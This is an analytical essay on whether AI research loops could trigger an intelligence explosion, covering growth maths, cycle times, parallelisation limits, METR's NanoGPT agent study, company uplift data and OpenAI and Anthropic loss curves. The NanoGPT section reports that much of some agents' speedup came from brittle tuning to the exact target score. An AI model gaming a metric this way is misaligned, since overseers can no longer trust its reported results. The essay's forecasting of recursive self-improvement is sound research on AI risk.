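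## Check the unit, the cycle time and the limits

If a company measures the feedback in its research loop and gets a number above one, forecasting an explosion from that number still requires knowing what the company measured, how long each cycle takes, and how much room for improvement is left.

### One record of progress, two answers

A chess rating is the logarithm of a more basic quantity, which Ord calls strength. If we ignore draws, a player with twice your strength beats you two games out of three and has a rating about 120 points higher. Suppose a chess program starts at a rating of 2,000 and gains 100 points in its first year, then 2 points more each year than the year before. Its rating grows by 5 percent in the first year and 3.9 percent in the eleventh, while the time its strength takes to double falls from 14 months to 12. Progress is therefore slowing when measured by percentage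 growth in rating, but accelerating when measured by strength.

The same problem comes up with AI benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* compares four measures of capability with a straight-line trend from 2023 onward, and finds that progress has sped up on three of them. One of the three is the *logarithm* of METR's time horizon. A straight line on that scale would already mean exponential growth, so the upward bend means that the time horizon itself grew faster than exponentially. The best fit for the three measures was a pair of straight lines, with a steeper one for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. That pattern is a single switch to a trend two to three times as fast, which is different from a trend that keeps getting steeper. (Several other curves fit almost as well.)

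Algorithmic efficiency is a better quantity for the test because doubling it has a definite meaning, which is that the same result takes half the compute. Some changes of unit, such as squaring efficiency, don't affect the answer. Squaring would halve β, but it would also halve the effect of a 1 percent rise in the measure on the supply of AI labour, and Tadepalli notes that the ratio between them stays the same. Taking a logarithm changes the answer, as it did in chess.

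A badly chosen unit can even make steady progress appear to reach infinity. Suppose an AI system fails at 10 percent of its tasks, and its failure rate falls by one percentage point a month. After five months it fails once in 20 tasks, and after nine months once in 100. After ten months it never fails, so the average number of tasks between failures is infinite. A graph of that average looks like runaway growth, although the success rate has risen in a straight line from 90 to 100 percent. Ord calls this a "coordinate singularity", a term from physics for an infinity that comes from the choice of measure.

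Ord thinks METR's time horizon is somewhat like this. An infinite horizon would mean that a system never failed at the kinds of task in the benchmark, however long they were. The system might still be bad at learning from a few examples or coming up with ideas.

So whether growth is faster than exponential depends on the unit. The unit matters less to whether growth reaches infinity by a definite date, because if a quantity passes every finite level by next June, so does its logarithm. Ord's result covers any two measures where one grows without limit exactly when the other does. Reliability can't exceed 100 percent, which is why it can look so different from the time between failures.

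### Accelerating without reaching infinity

Suppose some measure of AI progress grows by 10 percent in January, 20 percent in February, 30 percent in March, and so on. By the end of December it has risen about 310-fold, and it is growing faster than any exponential. But it is still finite on every future date, so in mathematical terms it has no finite-time singularity.

In the equation for the research loop, the speed of discovery is proportional to a fixed power of *A*, and any power above one gives both ever shorter doublings and infinity by a definite date. With other equations, the doublings can keep getting shorter without *A* ever becoming infinite. If the speed of discovery is proportional to *A* times its own logarithm, for example, *A* grows as an exponential of an exponential, which is extremely fast but finite at every date. Ord thinks such an equation could arise if each AI researcher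 became slightly more productive as the number of researchers grew.

Authors differ on which of the two they call an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues require capabilities to go to infinity, while Chan and colleagues mean a dramatic acceleration that fits years of progress into months or less. Tadepalli requires the growth rate to keep rising, and shows that this is equivalent to reaching infinity in that paper's model. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose experiments, finds that putting its measurements into the AI Futures Model raises the share of simulations with a "taste-only singularity" from 51 to 88 percent, under one set of the model's other parameters. "Singularity" here means only that doublings keep getting faster, so the result is much less strange than a literal reading of the word suggests.

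### How long one turn takes

An AI research loop improves in steps, as microphone feedback does. When a microphone is 30 metres from its loudspeaker, the feedback gets louder about every tenth of a second, the time sound takes to cross the gap. Ord calls the time each step of the research loop takes the *generation time*, and argues that models of intelligence explosions have neglected it.

Generation times vary widely. An agent can rewrite the software around its own model in seconds, pretraining a better model takes months, and replacing the machines that print computer chips takes decades.

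If the cycle time never changes, progress can't reach infinity in finite time, however large the gains, because only a finite number of cycles fit in that time and each adds a finite amount. Suppose a cycle takes three months and every cycle squares the system's ability, starting from 2. After a year the ability is 65,536. After two years, or eight cycles, it is a number with 78 digits, which is enormous but still finite.

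The delay also matters well before infinity. In the 17-month example, with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, every gain helps the AI researchers immediately. Suppose instead that they get an improved model only every three months, and the first doubling of efficiency still takes 4.5 months.

| Time since the start | Efficiency if gains help at once | Efficiency if gains help every three months |
|---|---|---|
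| 12 months | 13-fold | 8-fold |
| 18 months | About 1,900-fold | About 50-fold |
| 24 months | Infinite since month 19 | About 800-fold |

Progress still accelerates in the right-hand column, with a doubling about once a month by the end of the second year, but the most extreme part of the forecast is gone. A real company would fall somewhere between the columns because it can improve a model several times between training runs.

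*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) derives a related speed limit. Its model divides the strength of the feedback by the rate at which further progress gets harder, and small gains amplify themselves if this ratio is above one. If the ratio is 1.5 and a cycle takes three months, a small extra gain takes at least five months to double, however many researchers and chips the company adds. Only a shorter cycle or stronger feedback can reduce that time.

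### Ord's two conditions

Growth in steps reaches infinity in finite time only if it meets two conditions:

- The cycle times must add up to a finite total, even over infinitely many cycles. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher's paradoxes about infinitely many steps.
- The gains must add up without bound.

A loop can pass even if its gains shrink every cycle. In one such loop, the *n*th cycle takes 1/*n*^1.01 years and gains 1/*n* units, so the first cycle takes a year and gains 1 unit, and the second takes about half a year and gains half a unit. The cycle times add up to about 101 years and the gains add up without bound, so the total gain reaches infinity in about a century.

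If the cycles are very slightly longer, so that the *n*th takes 1/*n* years, the loop fails even with enormous gains. Suppose each cycle multiplies *A* by 2 to the power of *A*. Starting from 1, *A* goes to 2, then 8, then 2,048, and then to a number with 620 digits. The first million cycles take about 14 years, but 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... has no finite total, so the loop can't complete infinitely many cycles in a finite time.

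In just over two years, the failing loop produces its 620-digit number, while the passing loop gains about two units. So whether a loop meets the mathematical conditions may have little to do with how dangerous or useful it is in its first decade. The conditions are useful in practice because they show that a forecast of infinite growth depends on cycle times shrinking towards zero. Ord considers such shrinking highly unlikely in AI research, where some minimum time has to pass before anyone can make an improvement.

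### Growth spurts

Feedback that is above one today may not stay there. For example, it weakens in the growth spurts that Cunningham and colleagues describe, where AI improves only one of the two processes needed to train a model.

If A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes, overall efficiency *A* follows from

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

The inverse of efficiency is the compute needed, so the formula adds the compute needed for the two processes. Suppose the second process uses 90 of every 100 units of compute and is the only one AI can improve. AI does all the research on it, with λ and β as before, and nobody improves the first process.

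| Improvement in the second process | Total compute | Overall efficiency | Second process's share of compute | Growth rate of overall efficiency, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1.0 | 90% | 100% |
| 2-fold | 55 | 1.8 | 82% | 104% |
| 10-fold | 19 | 5.3 | 47% | 53% |
| 100-fold | 10.9 | 9.2 | 8% | 2% |

The loop accelerates at first. Its growth rate peaks about 5 percent above the starting value, before overall efficiency has doubled, and then collapses. Efficiency can never rise more than tenfold, because the first process always needs 10 units. The *r* of 1.39 was correct for the second process, but improving that process soon had little effect on overall efficiency.

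A spurt can also end because the process itself reaches a limit, like the chip code that can get at most twice as fast. Burtsev models this as a "recursive runway" of limited length, where progress becomes twice as hard each time the remaining distance halves. If the feedback starts out 2.5 times as strong as it needs to be and stays constant, it becomes too weak after 60 percent of the runway, measured on a logarithmic scale. A new approach to AI could extend the runway, so AI progress needn't stop there.

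### Low-hanging apples

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent that optimises an algorithm to a short robot picking apples. The robot is fast and cheap, but it can't reach the high branches. If *h* is the share of apples within its reach, then

apples left = h × e^(−a−b) + (1−h) × e^(−a)

where *a* is the picking that people have done and *b* the picking by robots. Suppose the robot can reach 30 percent of the apples and works alone. After it has picked 95 percent of those, 71.5 percent of all the apples are still on the tree. Doubling its effort lowers that only to 70.1 percent, and a second robot of the same height would be just as useless.

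Most models of the research loop count an agent as some number of researchers, so better agents permanently speed up research. In the apple model, by contrast, each new generation of agents causes a jump in progress, and then research returns to the human pace until a more capable generation arrives. Cunningham and Shetty estimate that agents in March 2026 could match around a month of professional work on an optimisation problem. They call this a very loose reading of the evidence, and elsewhere they say about a week.

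In AI research the robots can get taller, because the apples feed the next robot. Suppose raising the reach by one point exposes 0.8 percent of all the apples, and eating 1 percent of the apples raises the next robot's reach by 1.5 points. Each rise leads to another that is 1.2 times as large (0.8 × 1.5), and progress sustains itself without people. On a barer stretch of the tree, where one point exposes only 0.5 percent, the factor is 0.75 and the rises shrink. The loop can therefore start and stall several times as the robots get taller. Nobody has mapped where the undiscovered improvements in AI are, and Cunningham and Shetty offer this version only as a proof of concept.

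### Six agents and a stopwatch

In July, METR (2026) tested agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed score as quickly as possible on eight chips. People had already worked on the problem thoroughly, and contestants have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two since May 2024. METR wanted to find each agent's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people and the agent make equal progress. The agent makes more progress than people on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

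To estimate the cost of human progress, METR interviewed two leading contestants and had an AI model estimate the effort behind each record. These rough methods gave a figure of about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, for each 1 percent gain in speed. METR then started six agents, each running on a different model, from the March 2026 record of 85.56 seconds. Each agent had 32 chips and could spend up to $10,000 over five days.

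The apparent progress of the agents running on GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. The other four had horizons of $600 to $3,300. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, made training about 1.5 percent faster, and GPT-5.5 made it about 1 percent faster. At METR's price, $10,000 of human work would have bought a 4 percent speedup. After reviewing the agents' changes, the contest's maintainer described them overall as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and would have accepted roughly 60 percent of Claude Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's. Much of the rest came from brittle tuning to the exact target score.

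The apple model predicts steeply diminishing returns, but the study doesn't show a fixed reach. For the newer models, each doubling of spending brought roughly the same gain, even when spending reached thousands of dollars. The dollar figures also depend heavily on how much it costs people to gain 1 percent of speed. At $2,500, the best horizon is $3,300, but it drops to $120 if the cost is $1,000 and rises to $14,400 if the cost is $10,000. The agents worked alone, so the study can't show how much they would help a person. They also spent 70 to 90 percent of their budgets on experiments, probably wastefully, and by December newer models had replaced all six.

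### A million researchers at once

When a loop automates its research, the number of researchers can grow enormously. If λ is 0.6, multiplying the number of researchers by a million makes discovery about 4,000 times as fast, so a year's research takes a little over two hours. That seems impossible if the research includes a three-month training run.

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that standard growth models are wrong to put no limit on how much extra researchers can help in total. The models assume only that each extra researcher helps less than the last. Trammell's example is doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds.

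Some calculations in an AI experiment can't begin until others have finished, so more chips allow more experiments at once but don't shorten any one of them. The researchers also have to divide up the work and learn from each other's results. Copies of one model can share code and logs instantly, which may bring a large one-time improvement over human teams. But the copies have the same biases, and Trammell suspects that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

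Trammell therefore adds "parallelization technology" to the model, meaning whatever lets more researchers work usefully at the same time, such as software that coordinates teams of agents. If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as the research workforce grows, the usual test for acceleration still applies. If it improves more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than the technology as a whole, an explosion still happens, but more slowly. If it can only keep up with ordinary exponential growth, automation raises the growth rate once, but the rate doesn't keep rising indefinitely.

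An *r* below one still rules out an explosion in this model, but an *r* above one is no longer enough to produce one. Trammell thinks a technological explosion is still probable, but acknowledges that hardly anyone has studied how fast parallelization technology improves. The proposed test is to have larger and larger groups of agents work on a problem like NanoGPT for a fixed period and see when adding agents stops helping. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how far that point can move.

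### How many doublings?

Ord expects a real intelligence explosion to go through phases. In the first, people drive the research and progress is exponential. As AI takes over more of the research, the generation time drops towards machine speeds and progress accelerates. Once the generation time can't drop any further, progress is exponential again, only much faster. Finally it levels off near some limit.

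For example, suppose every cycle improves AI by 50 percent, and the cycle time falls from twelve months to one. AI improves 1.5-fold a year before the change and about 130-fold a year after it. Growth is exponential at a constant rate both before and after, and accelerates only while the cycle time is falling. A company that had settled into one-month cycles would therefore fail a test for self-sustaining acceleration, even though it was making more progress each year than in the whole decade before the change.

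For planning, the number of doublings the loop completes before *r* falls below one matters more than whether *r* is above one. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* simulates *r* falling steadily to zero over the 20 to 53 doublings that remain before software reaches its limit. The number of accelerating doublings is then the total multiplied by (1 − 1/*r*), where *r* is the starting value.

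| Starting *r* | 20 doublings to the limit | 33 doublings | 53 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.07 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| 1.2 | 3.3 | 5.5 | 8.9 |
| 1.39 | 5.6 | 9.3 | 15 |
| 2.0 | 10 | 17 | 27 |

The 17-month example reaches a tenfold pace only if *r* stays at 1.39 for about 8.5 doublings. If *r* instead declines in this way with 33 doublings left, the pace peaks at about four times its starting value, a little over a year and a half after the start. With 20 doublings left, it peaks at 2.3 times the starting value, and with 53, at about nine times.

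The steady decline is only an assumption, and the NanoGPT record provides a little evidence against a quick decline. As contestants cut the training time from three minutes to one and a half, the human effort behind each 1 percent reduction stayed about the same, as if ideas weren't getting harder to find. METR doubts this would hold over a wider range, and the evidence covers only a single doubling of speed on a very small model.

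Ord warns that no measurement over a finite period can show whether a loop will go to infinity, because that depends on what happens afterwards. Companies can still measure how *r* changes from one doubling to the next, and Ord suggests requiring them to report their generation times. At Tadepalli's central estimate of 1.07, even the longest runway in the table gives only three and a half accelerating doublings. With λ at 1, the last doubling would be less than a tenth shorter than the first, so the acceleration could end before anyone detected it.

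## Judge the loop as it stood in late 2026

By late 2026, AI companies had published enough about their own research for outsiders to attempt a rough estimate of the feedback. Cunningham and colleagues made one in September, asking how much a slightly better model would have to help a company's research for progress to accelerate without extra staff or chips.

### One point on the capabilities index

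They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which merges many benchmarks into one score. A point is a small step, the difference between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. Their test multiplies three numbers:

returns to research × rise in research effort per ECI point × ECI points per unit of efficiency > 1

The first number is about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort had each roughly tripled every year (ln 3 / ln 3 = 1). The third is about 6.5, because in Epoch AI's data each 2.7-fold increase in training compute (one unit of natural logarithm) goes with 6.5 more ECI points. Cunningham and colleagues assume that better algorithms raise the ECI as much as extra compute does. For the loop to sustain itself, the second number must therefore be above 1/6.5, which means one more ECI point must raise research effort by more than about 15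 percent.

Each doubling of efficiency raises the score by about 4.5 points. If returns to research are 1, that 4.5-point gain has to double the company's research effort just to keep the same pace. This means each point has to raise research effort by about 15 percent, compounded continuously.

To see how much a point had actually been worth, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. In early 2025 it wasn't clear that AI helped engineers at all. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is ln 4 / 16 = 0.087, or about 9 percent a point. The product is then 1 × 0.087 × 6.5 = 0.56, well short of one. The uplift would have had to be almost 12-fold for the loop to pass. (This product isn't the total feedback elasticity, but the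 two cross one at the same moment.)

### How much is a fourfold uplift worth?

The 9 percent relies on self-reported productivity. METR (2026) reviewed a similar survey in Anthropic's February risk report and found that it provided little evidence about the level of risk, because of its sample size, framing, and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers. In METR's own survey, technical workers reported uplifts of 1.4-fold to 2-fold. If the true uplift at Anthropic was 2-fold, the product drops to 0.28.

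Even if the fourfold uplift is accurate, it measures how fast people do their tasks, not how much research the company gets done, which also depends on having chips for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With the same compute, four times the labour speeds up progress only 2.1-fold, and the product is 0.31.

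Other corrections raise the estimate. An average over 16 points doesn't show changes along the way, and agents improved enormously in those fifteen months. If the uplift grew from nothing to 2-fold over the first 12 points and from 2-fold to 4-fold over the last four, the recent gain would be about 17 percent a point, and the loop would pass. Cunningham and colleagues think it likely that each point is worth more than the one before. They note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

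The returns to research might also be above 1. The threefold yearly gain in efficiency comes from a 2024 estimate for pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. Anson Ho's 2026 estimate for all of training is tenfold a year. If research effort still tripled each year, the returns would be ln 10 / ln 3, or about 2.1, and the loop would pass with the original 9 percent.

| Change to the calculation | Research effort per ECI point | Product (has to exceed 1) |
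|---|---|---|
| None | 8.7% | 0.56 |
| The uplift was 2-fold | 4.3% | 0.28 |
| Labour has an exponent of 0.55 | 4.8% | 0.31 |
| The second doubling took only four points | 17% | 1.13 |
| Efficiency rose 10-fold a year | 8.7% | 1.18 |

The numbers also come from different models, since the staff who reported a fourfold uplift were using Claude Mythos Preview and the 16 points are for Opus 4.8. Research effort was probably growing faster than threefold by 2026, because companies were running many more agents. If agents took up 5 percent of research spending and their compute grew 100-fold in a year, research effort would have grown about 3.6-fold. With efficiency still tripling, the product would drop to 0.49.

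The best single estimate is below one, but changing one uncertain input can put it above one. Two of the economists, writing for METR, call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. Chan and colleagues also conclude that the productivity gains are below the threshold and probably approaching it, but they seem to rely on the same calculation, so their agreement adds little evidence.

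### What the companies count

Anthropic and OpenAI have published data on how much their researchers use AI. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures lines of code rather than their value.

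METR researcher Thomas Kwa used the eightfold figure to study bottlenecks. If engineers can't merge more code without doing proportionally more of their other work, faster coding can raise the amount of code only up to a limit. For an engineer who used to spend half the day coding, the limit is double. An eightfold rise therefore suggests that the other work has sped up as well, or that engineers now merge a lot of code that wouldn't have been worth writing before. The second possibility is quite likely, as Anthropic says that its staff use Claude for jobs nobody would otherwise have done. (Kwa mentions that others at METR disagree with his assumptions.)

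A more relevant measurement concerns research decisions. Anthropic took 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had taken an unproductive direction. It showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. It preferred the model's idea 51 percent of the time for the best model of November 2025, and 64 percent of the time for Mythos Preview in April 2026.

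Anthropic deliberately picked moments when its researchers had chosen badly, so this doesn't mean that Claude has better judgement than they do. A Claude judge might also be biased toward suggestions from other Claudes. But every model was tested on the same moments, so the rise from 51 to 64 percent is decent evidence that the models are getting better at choosing the next step in an investigation. That is a much smaller decision than choosing what to investigate.

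The median OpenAI researcher, ranked by agent use, made only modest use of agents at the start of 2026. By mid-August, according to OpenAI, the median researcher was using agents daily and consuming more than $600 of computing a day at customer prices. That would be more than $150,000 over a year of 250 working days.

OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to coding agents rose 100-fold in six months. A share can't exceed 100 percent, so agents must have had 1 percent or less at the start, and much of the increase may simply reflect that low starting point. Still, a chip that runs an agent can't run an experiment at the same time, so the shift suggests that OpenAI expected more from the agents. The figure doesn't measure how much more research OpenAI got in return.

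OpenAI's November follow-up, *The jagged frontier*, sorts its measures into inputs, process and outputs. The outputs are lines of code, experiments and OpenAI's scores on the ECI. Only the ECI scores measure whether the models got better, and they also depend on training compute. A company could write twice as much code and run twice as many experiments without finding better algorithms any faster.

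### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic comes closest to the measurement we need, because it looked at the pace of improvement itself. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how a small METR team spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's records of model performance, training compute and staffing, and interviewing about 15 employees. METR concluded that the pace had roughly doubled, that faster growth in training compute didn't explain this, and that AI assistance accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

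The doubling could be anywhere from a 1.1-fold to a 2.9-fold increase, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. Including models from other companies makes it 1.4-fold. METR calls its 80 percent estimate tentative.

A doubled pace can also take several shapes on a graph. In a set of forum comments, *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), dprkay redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at the first Mythos model, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, fits quite well. Some of the jump may have come from size, since the Mythos models are a new and larger family. METR rejects a jump alone as the explanation, and dprkay's fit also includes a steeper slope. But a single change of slope shows only that progress got faster once, not that it keeps accelerating.

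*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) considers what the assessment implies for each link of the feedback loop. The link from better models to more research labour is much stronger than Davidson had thought, since a moderate rise in ECI produced a lot of extra labour. The link from labour to total research effort is a little stronger, because extra labour couldn't have doubled the pace if compute were a severe bottleneck. Compute could still become one as labour keeps growing. The link from effort to better models also looks a little stronger, because some of the recent progress came from research that had become easier, such as reinforcement learning.

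Davidson thinks this is evidence for accelerating progress, but that it "could go either way". One reason is a disagreement over compute. Davidson says that growth in labour has sped up but growth in compute has not. Tadepalli argues that if AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic had a strong incentive to give them more chips for their experiments. Accounting for those chips would cut AI's share of the acceleration from 80 percent to less than half.

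Greenblatt's formula shows why the cut is so large. If AI doubles research labour and the company doubles its research compute to match, the pace of research doubles. The extra labour alone would have made research only 2^0.55, or 1.46, times as fast, giving 46 percent of that increase.

METR's finding doesn't settle this because it covers only training compute, and the chips that test ideas are a separate and usually larger expense. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, says in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations each to train, often far less. Enormous training runs are therefore an unlikely explanation for Anthropic's progress, but his disclosure doesn't show how much compute went into the experiments beforehand. Anthropic has records of that compute. If its experiment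 compute grew no faster in 2026 than in 2024, Davidson is right about this point and the case for strong feedback improves.

### A sudden drop in loss

During pretraining, a model learns to predict text. Its loss, or log-perplexity, measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. Companies used to keep these numbers secret. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, gives them for the company's models since GPT-3.5.

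Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the data for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. All the losses are for the same text, which OpenAI took from its own codebase and kept out of training. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines, which show the loss falling by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast.

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of the values. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. At about 0.76, a model began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one. Pachocki thinks that an avalanche of advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027,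 much like the one in mathematics.

AI agents that find better training methods could explain the drop. But so could several other things.

*Delayed human research.* gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that once it solved its problems, it could apply two years of ordinary human research at once and use chips it had already accumulated. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the company's spring model, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition together. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but considers it the explanation to beat and criticises METR for leaving it out.

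The published numbers fit this fairly well. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so a fall from 0.91 to 0.76 by late 2026 averages about 0.04 a year, a quarter of the rate since February. The timing fits too. OpenAI's pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3, which came out at the start of February. If its main training run took the usual three or four months, it began in 2025, before most of the 100-fold increase in agent use. Agents therefore can't have done much for GPT-5.3, though they may well have helped with the later models.

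More compute could explain some of the drop, because loss falls when a company trains a bigger model for longer, even if its algorithms stay the same. Each doubling of compute normally reduces loss by less than the one before, so compute would have had to grow very quickly to produce the whole drop. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of the drop came from compute without knowing how much was used to train each model.

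*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) reports Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the graph is a measurement artefact. The post expresses doubt about this, but OpenAI admits that the set of test text is small. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how its models divide text into pieces, which can shift the loss if nobody corrects for it. Newer models may also have learned from more code that resembles OpenAI's, which would help them on this test more than on others.

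Anthropic's data make a pure measurement problem less likely. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on 4 December, includes the company's own loss curve, with three unreleased models from August, September and November. 机器之心 reports that the November model has a much lower loss than its predecessors. That model also has a clearly higher capability score than Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model. OpenAI's backlog can't explain a drop in loss at Anthropic, though one model is weak evidence of a trend.

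Even a real sevenfold change in the loss curve wouldn't mean sevenfold faster AI progress, because loss doesn't capture gains from reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, a reasoning model from April 2025. Their losses were about the same, but their capability scores were 127 and 149. (Epoch AI puts o3 at 147.) At 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold increase in training compute, a 22-point gain would take about 30 times the compute. Progress from 2023 to 2025 was therefore much faster than the flat part of the curve suggests, and the change in 2026 was smaller than the curve suggests.

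To test for feedback using loss, we would have to convert loss into algorithmic efficiency. Suppose that with a fixed training method, ten times the compute lowers the loss by 0.05. (The number is invented, and in reality the effect shrinks as the loss gets lower.) With that method, lowering the loss by 0.15 would take 1,000 times the compute. If a new model's loss is 0.15 lower than its predecessor's but it was trained with only ten times the compute, better algorithms and data account for the remaining factor of 100. OpenAI could make this calculation possible for its own models by publishing their training compute and a curve of loss against compute for a fixed training method.

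### Subtract the inputs that grew

Suppose an AI company's algorithms are improving twice as fast as they were a year ago, but the company has also doubled its research staff and tripled its compute for experiments. In Greenblatt's formula, the extra staff alone would multiply the pace by 2^0.55, or 1.46, and the extra compute by 3^0.45, or 1.64, which together make 2.4. The company's loop fails the test because the pace only doubled. With staff and compute fixed, it would have dropped to 2/2.4, or 83 percent of what it was.

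Those increases are typical. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff at leading companies grew two- to threefold a year and that the world's stock of AI chips grew 3.3-fold a year.

The doubling does show that something changed. In earlier years the company's inputs grew just as quickly, but its pace stayed about the same because ideas got harder to find. For the pace to double, AI must have made research at least twice as productive, or some kind of research must have become easier. Either can be true while the feedback alone is still too weak to overcome the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

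A similar correction applies to the effect of the chips that run the agents. If a company upgrades its agents and also gives them 100 times as many chips, both changes give its researchers more help, but only the upgrade is feedback. The company could separate the two effects by giving teams the same computing budget and comparing those that have the new model with those that keep the old one.

A full adjustment therefore requires records over time of staff, training compute, experiment compute and the compute that runs agents, plus an estimate of how much each one matters. Greenblatt's exponents are only one person's model. With an exponent of 0.3 on compute and 0.7 on labour, the company's extra inputs would multiply its pace by 2.3 instead of 2.4. The difference is small because staff and compute grew at similar rates. The choice of exponents would matter much more if either staff or compute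 alone had grown tenfold.

Anthropic and METR probably have most of these records, but Anthropic redacted the evidence that METR found most informative. Outsiders know that the pace roughly doubled while several inputs were growing quickly, but not what the pace would have been without that growth.

### Closure, feedback and milestones in December 2026

**Closure.** The research loop at the leading companies almost certainly couldn't run at anything like its current speed without people (about 97 percent confidence). People still choose the priorities at Anthropic and OpenAI, and Claude led only 26 percent of Anthropic's research work in August, with human supervision. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. A loop without people would eventually stop when an agent got stuck on such a bug.

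It is harder to rule out that the agents could keep finding *some* improvements, however slowly, which is all that Cotra's "adequacy" requires. No company has reported trying this. About 85 percent confidence that the loop hadn't reached adequacy seems reasonable, with lower confidence for the companies' unreleased models. In May, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60 percent chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028.

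With staff and compute fixed, the feedback was probably still below one (about 75 percent confidence), for three reasons. Cunningham and colleagues' central estimate is 0.56. While AI contributes only part of the research effort, the returns to research must be well above 1 for the feedback to exceed one, and most estimates that include experiment compute are not that high. A loop with weaker feedback and fast-growing inputs might also produce a doubling of about the size observed at Anthropic.

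The confidence is no higher because the autumn evidence is newer than the calibration and mostly points the other way. Each step in capability seems to add more research labour than the last, and METR saw no bottleneck ahead. On both Davidson's reading and Tadepalli's simulations, the chance that feedback will exceed 1 when AI does nearly all the research is close to even.

OpenAI reached its research intern milestone by its own definition (about 95 percent confidence). Its next goal is an automated AI researcher, which would set its own research questions. OpenAI aims to build one by March 2028 (Fortune, 2026). No public evidence shows that any company had AI able to match the best human researchers in all their work, and probably none did (about 90 percent confidence). Tests may soon be unable to settle this. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities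 are improving rapidly*, found that the relevant skills are also getting harder to measure.

Forecasters now expect the remaining milestones much sooner. In the *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of 10 November, the AI Futures Project's contributing forecasters all said that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down a lot. Previously, even the forecaster with the earliest estimate gave only a 50 percent chance of such AI arriving before 2029. The forecasters also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

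Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company, so their forecast doesn't independently confirm that speedup. The forecast is also mostly about skill. Davidson, who is less confident than the AI Futures Project that progress will keep accelerating, moved a lot towards expecting earlier automation of AI research but only moderately towards expecting an intelligence explosion. If the automated researcher arrives in 2027 and the returns to research are 0.8, Davidson would still expect progress to become two or three times as fast, and thinks society couldn't handle even that.
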